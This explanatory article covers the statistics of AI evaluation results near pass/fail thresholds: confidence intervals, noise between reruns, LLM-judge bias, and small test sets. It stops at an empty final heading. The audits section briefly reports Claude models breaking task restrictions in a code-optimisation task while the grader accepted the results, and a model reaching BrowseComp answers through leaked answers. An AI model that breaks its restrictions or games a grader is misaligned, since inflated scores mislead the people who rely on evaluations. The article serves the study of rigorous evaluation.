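# When to rerun or audit an AI evaluation result that falls close to a decision threshold

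## What makes an evaluation result too close to call?

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It consists of test items, each a single question or task, and a rule for scoring the model's answers. A run is one complete pass through the test items. In the simplest evaluations, the model gets each item either right or wrong, and its score for the run is the percentage it got right.

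People often use an evaluation score to make a decision, and the decision boundary is the score at which that decision changes. For example, a company might release a model only if it answers at least 80% of the questions correctly. Some scores are so close to the boundary that a different selection of questions, or a second run on the same questions, could have reversed the decision. Evaluators then have to choose between accepting the result, repeating the run and inspecting the test for faults.

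### Where boundaries occur

A release gate is a test that a model must pass before its developer offers it to users. China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, includes one. An assessor picks at least 1,000 questions at random from a question bank, and at least 90% of the model's outputs must be free of the safety risks the standard lists. In two further tests of at least 300 questions each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the assessor then records the result as compliant or non-compliant. With 1,000 questions, a model meets the 90% requirement with 900 acceptable outputs but not with 899.

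The threshold can also be another model's score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, Galleon scores 83.6% and Dreadnought 86.7%. This gap of 3.1 points, about five problems, is too close to call because the 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of values that the data leave plausible, runs from 7.2 points in Dreadnought's favour to 1.0 point in Galleon's. On MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, Galleon leads by only 2.5 points, but the whole interval, from 1.2 to 3.8 points, is in its favour. The MATH result is more conclusive despite the smaller gap because the test has about thirty times as many problems.

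Developers also use evaluations to rule out a dangerous capability, in which case a low score is a pass. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published with the model in November 2025, describes research tasks meant to show that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. A score below 0.6 would rule that capability out, and a higher score would call for closer scrutiny. The model scored 0.604. A separate evaluation, tied to a lower level of capability, had a threshold of 50% on 45 hard software-engineering problems. The model solved 21, two short of a majority. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the researcher threshold, partly because none of the 18 employees it surveyed believed that it had. The company has since put less emphasis on binary thresholds like these, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary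 of the system card for its later Claude Mythos Preview.

### A model that scores 78% and needs 80%

A model that answers 156 of 200 test items correctly scores 78% and misses an 80% threshold by four items. How much that failure means depends on how far chance alone could have moved the score.

The 200 items are a sample of the questions that the evaluation might have contained. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the full set the "question universe". The decision should rest on the model's true score, which is its average over that universe, but the evaluator sees only its score on the sampled questions. Randomness in the model's answers adds to the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

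The typical size of the error follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the model's true score is p, written as a fraction, and that the items are independent draws from the question universe. Each item is then worth 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and its average value is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that value, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add up, so the number of correct answers among n items has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n. Dividing by n divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one that chance alone produces, is the square root of this:

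standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Because p is unknown, the evaluator uses the measured score instead, as Miller does. For the model with 156 correct answers, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 200) = 0.029, or 2.9 points, which is almost six items. The model missed the boundary by four items, which is less than the amount chance typically moves the score.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score. Here it is 78% plus or minus 5.7 points, or about 72% to 84%. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. The 80% threshold lies well inside this interval, so the data are compatible with a true score above the threshold or well below it. For tests with fewer than a few hundred items, this kind of interval tends to understate the uncertainty, as Bowyer, Aitchison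 and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because it shrinks with the square root of n. The standard error also depends on the score, and is largest at 50% and smaller towards 0% and 100%. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of a 100-question school mathematics test by changing details such as the numbers in each question. The accuracy of Llama3-8B-instruct, a small open model, ranged from roughly 69% to 81% across the versions, while the stronger GPT-4o scored higher and varied less, from about 91% to 98%. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, re-analysed these results and found the ranges unsurprising, because the calculation above predicts variation at least as wide. With a threshold of 80%, the small model could have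 passed or failed depending on which version the evaluator used.

### How often chance reverses the decision

A wrong decision is either a false pass, where the model passes although its true score is a failing one, or a false fail, where it fails although its true score is a passing one. With a boundary of 80%, the binomial distribution (the probability of each possible number of correct answers) gives these chances of a wrong decision from a single run.

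| True score | Wrong decision | Chance with 200 items | Chance with 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | false pass | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 76% | false pass | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 78% | false pass | 28% | 2% |
| 80% | false fail | 46% | 49% |
| 82% | false fail | 20% | 1% |
| 84% | false fail | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 86% | false fail | under 1% | under 0.1% |

If the pass threshold is 80%, a model whose true score is 82% should pass, but it fails about one 200-item run in five because its true score is less than one standard error above the threshold. With 2,000 items, it fails about one run in a hundred. A model whose true score is 86% is unlikely to fail either test by chance.

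The row for 80% is different because the model is exactly at the threshold. More items shrink the standard error, but about half of the model's possible scores fall on each side however long the test is, and extra items only bring the odds of passing closer to even. (On 200 items it passes slightly more often than it fails, because a score of exactly 160 counts as a pass.) Engineers who certify physical products face the same problem. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, warns its customers that when a laboratory compares a measurement with a tolerance limit and ignores the uncertainty, the risk of a false acceptance or a false rejection can reach 50% for results at the limit.

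The risk depends on how many standard errors separate the true score from the boundary, so a two-point gap that is small on a 200-item test is large on a 2,000-item one. The evaluator cannot read this risk directly from the table, because the table starts from the true score and the evaluator has only the measured one. But the evaluator can use the same calculation to test a particular suspicion, such as that the model with 156 correct answers has a true score of exactly 80%. If it did, it would still get 156 or fewer right in about one run in four, so the result is poor evidence that the model falls short.

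### Clear pass, clear fail and the zone between

Evaluators can treat a result as too close to call if its confidence interval contains the decision threshold. A result is a clear pass if the whole interval lies on the passing side of the threshold, and a clear fail if it lies on the failing side.

On the 200-item test with a boundary of 80%, the simple 95% interval makes any score of 170 or more a clear pass and any score of 147 or less a clear fail. Scores from 148 to 169 (74% to 84.5%) are too close to call, including the score of 156. On 2,000 items, that range narrows to roughly 78% to 82%. The 95% level is a convention, and an evaluator who is more worried about one kind of mistake than the other has reason to set different limits.

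In a dangerous-capability test, a low score is a pass, so a clear pass needs an interval wholly below the boundary. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 problems, or 46.7%. Treated as a single run, that score has a standard error of about 7.4 points and a simple interval of roughly 32% to 61%. Averaging over several trials, as Anthropic's threshold prescribes, would remove some of the randomness in the model's answers, but 45 problems would still be a small sample. The score is formally below the boundary but too close to call. The standard-error formula for right-or-wrong items does not fit the score of 0.604, which is a weighted average over tasks that allow partial credit.

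Instrument calibration has used a middle category of this kind. Under *Decision Rule*, from NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, an instrument passes only if its result is inside the specification limit by more than the measurement uncertainty. If the margin is smaller, the certificate records a "conditional pass", and NSAI warns that the instrument may not meet its specification. A result on the limit or just outside it is a "conditional fail".

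Recent proposals for software release gates also allow a third outcome, though they do not all define it by uncertainty. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a build goes forward if it meets every threshold and is rejected if any measure falls below a critical line, such as 70% of the target. Engineers triage narrow misses manually. Under such a rule, somebody would examine a score of 156 out of 200 but not a score of 161, although chance could as easily have produced either, so false passes would go unchecked. The rule in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) is closer to the zones described here because it allows three outcomes at a threshold and uses upper and lower 95% bounds on the rate of wrongful releases. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which covers systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, human review depends instead on which checks failed,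 and missing evidence can never produce a pass.

### Reruns and audits

When a result is too close to call, an evaluator can rerun the evaluation, on the same items or on fresh ones, to reduce the influence of chance. Rerunning it on the same items averages out only the variation in the model's answers, while using fresh items also reduces the effect of which items happened to be chosen.

All of this assumes that the test measures what it claims to. If it does not, the score can be precise and still wrong, and another run will probably reproduce the error. The remedy is to audit the test by inspecting its items, transcripts, scoring and setup. Anthropic had this problem with two variants of a task in which the model speeds up code under restrictions. The surrounding software kept prompting the model to consider whether it could do more, which often led Claude models to break the restrictions.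 The grader did not reject the resulting solutions, so the scores were spuriously high. Anthropic found the cause by looking at what the models had done, and stopped treating the two variants as reliable.

The test items can also be faulty. The 45 software problems in the Opus 4.5 evaluation come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels "Flawed". Anthropic used only problems it considered valid. Still, if the scoring had wrongly rejected two correct solutions, fixing those errors would turn a result two problems short of a majority into a majority.

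The same arithmetic applies to the model that needs 160 correct answers and has 156. Suppose the answer key is wrong for four of the 44 items marked wrong, and the model answered those four correctly. Its score should then be 160, which is a pass. A rerun on the same items would mark those correct answers wrong again, and new items from the same careless source would probably have faulty keys at a similar rate.

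An audit can lead to a partial rerun. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved the software that detects when a model has reached an answer by an unintended route on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. For the single-agent result, the company marked three newly flagged solutions as incorrect without a rerun, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent result, it reran only the 11 flagged problems with the leaked answers blocked, and the model still solved eight of them. That score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A drop of that size is too small to affect most decisions, but it would reverse one if the original score had cleared the threshold by only a tenth of a point.

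## Which kinds of noise does a rerun remove?

A rerun on the same items reduces run-to-run noise, which is the variation in the model's answers to the same item, but not item-sampling noise, which comes from the choice of items. How much the rerun helps depends on how large each kind of noise is.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose the model answers item i correctly with probability pᵢ, which is high for easy items and low for hard ones. The true score p is the average of pᵢ over the question universe. Let B be the variance of pᵢ between items. The score on item i also varies from run to run, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and W is the average of that variance over the items.

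If the evaluator draws n independent items and runs each one K times, the average result on an item has variance B + W/K. Repetition shrinks the W part but leaves B alone, because a hard item is as hard on the tenth run as on the first. Averaging over the n items then divides the whole by n:

variance of the mean score = B/n + W/(nK)

For right-or-wrong items, B and W add up to p(1 − p), so the formula for a single run is the same as before. Miller described this split in 2024, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls B "data variance" and W "prediction variance."

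The table gives the standard error, in points, for a 100-item test with B = 0.10 and W = 0.06. These values of B and W fit a true score of 80%.

| Runs | Claim about similar questions in general | Claim about these 100 questions only | 100 fresh items in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

If the claim concerns similar questions in general, ten runs on the same items cut the standard error only from 4.0 to 3.3 points. More runs could never bring it below 3.2 points, the standard error from the B/n term alone. If the claim concerns only these 100 questions, the choice of items adds no error, so the B/n term drops out and ten runs cut the standard error from 2.4 to 0.8 points. The last column is again for questions in general and shows the standard error from the same number of answers on fresh items.

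A common mistake is to pool the 1,000 answers from ten runs and treat them as 1,000 independent items. That gives a standard error of 1.3 points, but the correct figure for a general claim is 3.3. Miller warns against this because ten answers to one question are not independent draws. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although it later splits the variance correctly.

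### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The two kinds of claim now have standard names. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, applied the distinction to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

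NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, gives wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Two models could therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes noise from sampling items, which doesn't apply to a fixed set of questions. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, and more runs per item make the estimate more precise.

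Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each AI model's capability and each question's difficulty. It produced similar scores with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which the evaluator can partly check.

The regression also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models answered the same question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. Rerunning the same items would therefore help more with the logic task.

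Whether reruns settle a close result can depend on which of the two accuracies the evaluator is estimating. Suppose the evaluator takes the model that got 156 of 200 items right and reruns it on the same items, and 26 items change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Two answers to an item differ in correctness with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so W is about half the share of items that changed, or 0.13 / 2 = 0.065. That leaves about 0.107 for B. Now suppose eight more runs bring the total to ten and the average is still 78%. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is 2.4 points and the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 83%, so the result is still too close to call. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error is 0.6 points and the interval runs from about 77% to 79%, which is a clear fail.

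NIST lets the evaluator choose between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy suits a test whose items are themselves the requirement, such as a list of 200 requests that a product must handle. Most release gates and dangerous-capability tests use their items as a sample of a wider range of tasks, so generalized accuracy is the relevant measure. An evaluator who reruns such a test on the same items and reports the narrow interval for benchmark accuracy overstates what the reruns established.

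### How much repetition can achieve

Unlimited repetition would divide the variance by 1 + W/B, which is the largest possible gain from rerunning. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this factor for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt, or 15,840 runs in all. The median across the models was 1.34, and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Repetition could therefore narrow a confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the largest factor. In the 100-item example the factor is 1.6, near the top of that range.

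Reruns reduce the variance more in Miller's illustration, which assumes that the probabilities pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, making W twice as large as B. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. Zhou and Wen's measurements come from one benchmark at one temperature setting, but they suggest that Miller's assumption can make reruns look more useful than they are.

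Run-to-run noise can be a larger share of the total for tasks that require web searches and several steps. Mustahsan and colleagues gave models 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, a set of such tasks, and reported the ratio B/(B + W). For GPT-5 with web search, the ratio was about 0.75 to 0.77 on the two easier levels, so about a quarter of the variance came from inconsistency between runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, it was 0.30, but this estimate is rough because the level has 26 questions and GPT-4o solved 6.6% of them on average.

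For a fixed total number of answers, the formula gives the smallest standard error when each answer comes from a different item. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 answers in which B is five times W. Running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten items 40 times each. Once the evaluator has used every available item, repeating items is the only way to add more answers.

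New items also cost money to write and check. Zhou and Wen give the most economical number of runs per item as √(W·c_p / (B·c_g)), where c_p is the cost of adding an item and c_g is the cost of one run on it. In the 100-item example, if a new item costs 50 times as much as a run, the best number is between five and six runs. They found that precision changed little near the best value. On their benchmark, the main reason to repeat runs was to estimate W and B, and two or three runs were enough for that.

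### Items that come in groups

Both B/n and the simple standard error assume that items are independent, but many tests contain several questions about the same passage or the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so another question about that passage adds less information than a question about a new one.

In 2024 Miller brought a correction for this into AI evaluation from the social sciences, where it is known as the clustered standard error. It starts with the squared simple standard error. For every pair of different items in the same group, it multiplies one item's distance from the mean score by the other's. It then adds up these products, counting each pair in both orders, and divides the total by n²:

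clustered SE² = simple SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two items in the same group and s̄ is the mean score. If items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. At the extreme, if all items in each group have the same result, each group counts as one observation.

Miller calculated both the simple and the clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension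 tests were probably too narrow.

For the 200-item test, the correction could raise the standard error from 2.9 to about 5.1 points if the items were five questions on each of 40 passages and results within a passage had a correlation of 0.5. Rerunning the same items would not reduce the error that comes from the choice of passages. Adding questions about the same passages would not help much either, so a rerun on new items needs new passages too.

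### Run-to-run noise in AI agents

Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, have more opportunities to diverge between runs than a model that answers a single question. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. It is the better guide because the gap between best and worst tends to widen with more runs.

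Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with one of the scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Using the formula, multiplying the squared standard deviation (0.014²) by 500 tasks gives a W of about 0.10, so run-to-run noise accounts for roughly half of the total variance, p(1 − p). For the stronger Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% with the other scaffold, the share is only about a quarter. These shares are approximate because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

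The noise was also visible on individual tasks. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. In five attempts it would solve about 53% of them at least once, but only about 16% every time. Its result on more than a third of the tasks therefore depended on the run. All three models have open weights and are well behind the current frontier. For a model that solves nearly everything, p(1 − p) is small, which limits both kinds of noise.

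*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) reports inconsistency in more capable models as well. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 other τ-bench tasks with known errors. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. The average is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. With many runs it approaches 1 − 4W, so the W of 0.06 in the earlier example would correspond to a consistency of 0.76.

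Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a new model has the same W as its predecessor, even if the new one scores higher.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on an earlier version of the study with 14 models, explains why the pattern of failures matters. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its developer can look for the weakness and fix it. If another agent with the same score fails different tasks on each run, the developer has no particular task to fix.

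### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so every run should be identical. However, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial models still give different answers to the same request.

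One cause of differences between runs is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

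tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) summarises an experiment by Thinking Machines in which 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. The first difference appeared at around the 103rd token. The company's remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, but an evaluator who uses a commercial service cannot install it there.

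In a long task, a small difference between runs can decide the result. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which covers 30 runs per configuration on six benchmarks, also reports variation at temperature zero.

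Lowering the temperature can make a close decision less reliable. In the SWE-bench study, the standard deviation between runs never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose. DeepSWE-preview's average with one scaffold also dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%, far more than the noise an evaluator might hope to remove. If users will run the model at its normal temperature, the score at temperature zero doesn't measure the performance they will get.

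Miller gives a mathematical reason not to change the temperature. In one example, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At normal temperature, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly if that chance was above one half and always answers wrongly if it was below. W falls to zero but B rises to 1/4, so the total for a single run is unchanged, and all of the noise now comes from item sampling, which reruns on the same items cannot reduce. For questions that need no written reasoning, Miller recommends scoring the model by the probability it gives to the correct answer, which removes W without changing the model's behaviour.

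### Infrastructure noise

The computers that run a test can also change the score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model with six resource setups on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works on a computer's command line. The strictest setup stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest setup.

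Part of the difference came from crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks in the strictest setup to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, but the score did not change significantly because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. With no resource limit, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

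A rerun with the same limits leaves this effect in place, so finding it takes an audit.

Some noise comes from conditions that change over time. Anthropic noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slowed the model's responses, though it has not measured the effect. If so, ten runs on one afternoon happen under similar conditions, so the spread among them understates the real uncertainty. Anthropic recommends running public coding tests at several times of day and on several days.

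### Noise and bias from an LLM judge

Many tests have answers that a simple program cannot check, so evaluators use a second language model to grade them. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists these judges as a source of uncertainty. A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, and this variation becomes part of W. In the GAIA experiment by Mustahsan and colleagues, the model o4-mini graded the answers, so the measured inconsistency includes the judge's as well as the agent's.

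An evaluator can separate the judge's noise from the model's by saving the answers and having the judge grade them again, which usually costs less than rerunning the model. If the verdict changes on four of 200 answers (2%), the judge contributes about half that rate, or 0.01, to W. Grading each answer several times would reduce that part.

Even when a judge's mistakes are random, they can shift the average score. Suppose a model's true score is 80%, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones. The rejections lower the score by 4 points and the acceptances raise it by only 1, because the model has four times as many correct answers as incorrect ones. The expected score is 77%, and reruns with the same judge would bring the average closer to 77%, not to 80%.

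If people have checked enough verdicts to establish both error rates, the evaluator can reverse this calculation by subtracting the rate of wrong acceptances from the score and dividing by one minus the sum of the two rates. With these rates, the model with 156 correct answers gets a corrected score of (0.78 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 81%, which is above the boundary. The correction also raises the standard error from 2.9 to about 3.3 points, not counting uncertainty in the error rates.

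## How much can a small test set settle?

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score assumes that measured scores are normally distributed around the true score. The central limit theorem makes this approximately true when the score is an average of many independent results. With only a few dozen items, the approximation is often poor and the interval is usually too narrow, so an evaluator who relies on it will treat some results as clearly above or below the threshold when the true score could be on either side.

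### Why the usual interval is too narrow

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. Its weakness is that it calculates the standard error from the measured score. If a model answers all 15 questions on a test correctly, the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 15) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Getting every question wrong likewise gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition from 2025, along with intervals that extended below 0% or above 100%.

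Strong models often get perfect scores on short tests. A model with a true score of 95% answers all 15 questions correctly in 46% of runs (0.95¹⁵). In those runs the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width and misses the true score. The "95%" interval can therefore contain the true score in at most 54% of runs. Less extreme results have a milder form of the same problem, because luck that raises a strong model's score also shrinks its estimated standard error and narrows the interval.

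Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0% and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each score and test size, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on shorter tests. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test's own results, also fell short of 95%. If every answer in a run is correct, every resample is all correct, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width.

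*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports larger shortfalls in simulations for evalstats, a free package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. The simulated models had 12 true scores from 2% to 98%, several of them near the extremes, where the Wald interval performs worst. The table shows how often each 95% interval contained the true score.

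| Items | Wald | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| 80 | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% |

Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true score. With 15 items, the Wald interval contained the true score 85% of the time, and the Wilson interval (explained in the next section) contained it 96% of the time. With 100 items, the Wald interval was almost exactly right on these data. The number of items the Wald interval needs therefore depends on the true score, which the evaluator doesn't know. For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the Wald interval is safe, and recommend methods that work at any size.

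### Three better intervals

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave a model ten attempts to break into a simulated computer network, called a cyber range. The model completed the range three times. Three methods give a more reliable interval for this result than the Wald formula.

The Wilson interval contains every possible true score p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, where the standard error comes from p and not from the measured score. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation in p. With m for the measured score, n for the number of items and z = 1.96, its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

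( m + z²/2n ± z√( m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The z² terms keep the interval from shrinking to a point at 0% or 100%, and they move its centre towards 50%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead of the bell curve. If a model completes three of ten attempts, the lower end of the interval is the true completion rate that would produce three or more completions only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate that would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This method guarantees that the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

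The third method is Bayesian and initially assumes that all true scores between 0% and 100% are equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 156 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.6% to 58.4% | 100% to 100% | 72.3% to 83.7% |
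| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 72.2% to 100% | 71.8% to 83.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.7% to 65.2% | 69.2% to 100% | 71.6% to 83.5% |
| Beta posterior | 10.9% to 61.0% | 71.5% to 99.8% | 71.8% to 83.2% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters with 200 items, and the model with 156 correct answers is too close to an 80% threshold to call under all four methods. The choice can change the decision when there are only ten items. If a rule required a completion rate above 5%, three completions in ten would be too close to call using the Wald interval but a clear pass using the other three.

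Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Beta posterior, and regard Clopper-Pearson as wider than necessary. In their simulations, Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider on average and contained the true score 97.6% of the time. The Beta method had an advantage in the main simulation because the true scores came from the same uniform distribution that it assumes, but it also generally did at least as well as the Wald interval when they tried other distributions. Arawjo chose Wilson for right-or-wrong items.

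*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) is less strict, and considers any of the standard methods except Wald reasonable. It reports that the Wilson interval contains the true value as little as 89% of the time in one extreme case, with 11 items and a true score of 95%, and describes the extra width of Clopper-Pearson as a modest drawback. For a dangerous-capability test, where a false pass may be far worse than a false fail, Clopper-Pearson's coverage guarantee is a good reason to accept the wider interval.

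The Beta posterior can also give the probability that a model's true score meets the threshold. For the model with 156 correct answers out of 200, the probability of a true score of at least 80% is about 22%. That figure depends on the starting assumption about the true score. An evaluator who knows that similar models usually score between 75% and 85% could justify a different assumption, although Bowyer and colleagues warn that such choices are often hard to defend.

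### What ten attempts can show

If a second model completes the same cyber range in six attempts out of ten, compared with the first model's three, its completion rate is twice as high, but the evidence that it is the better model is weak. By Fisher's exact test, if the models were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the chance of a split at least as uneven as six to three would be 37%. The second model would need nine completions to bring this chance below 5%, since eight would leave it at 7%.

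Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues note, but a less conservative test would not make six completions against three convincing evidence of a difference. An evaluator would need about 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 30% and 60%.

Ten attempts can still be enough if the decision depends on whether the model can complete the range at all. Three completions are enough to show that it can, provided they were genuine. Failing all ten would not rule this out, because the model could have a true completion rate of 26% and still fail every attempt about 5% of the time.

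The interval of 7% to 65% also applies only to this one cyber range. The ten attempts are repeated runs on a single item, so they provide little evidence of how the model would do against other networks. evalstats would not print an interval for this result, because it reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### One item on a 30-item test

Developers often test models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose two exams have 30 problems in total. Each problem is worth about 3.3 percentage points, so a model scores 76.7% with 23 correct answers and 80% with 24, and no score in between is possible. If the threshold is 80%, that one answer decides whether the model passes.

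The Wilson interval for 23 correct answers runs from 59% to 88%, and the one for 24 runs from 63% to 90%. The two results provide almost the same evidence but lead to opposite decisions. One ambiguous problem, or one answer in a format the scoring program fails to recognise, would shift the score as much as a 3.3-point change in the model's ability.

An evaluator can check whether a Wilson interval contains the boundary without using the full formula, by calculating the standard error at the boundary and seeing whether the score is more than 1.96 standard errors away. For 30 items and a boundary of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 points, and 1.96 times that is 14.3 points. Scores of 29 and 30 are therefore clear passes, scores of 19 or less are clear fails, and scores from 20 to 28 are too close to call.

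### Tests that are smaller than they look

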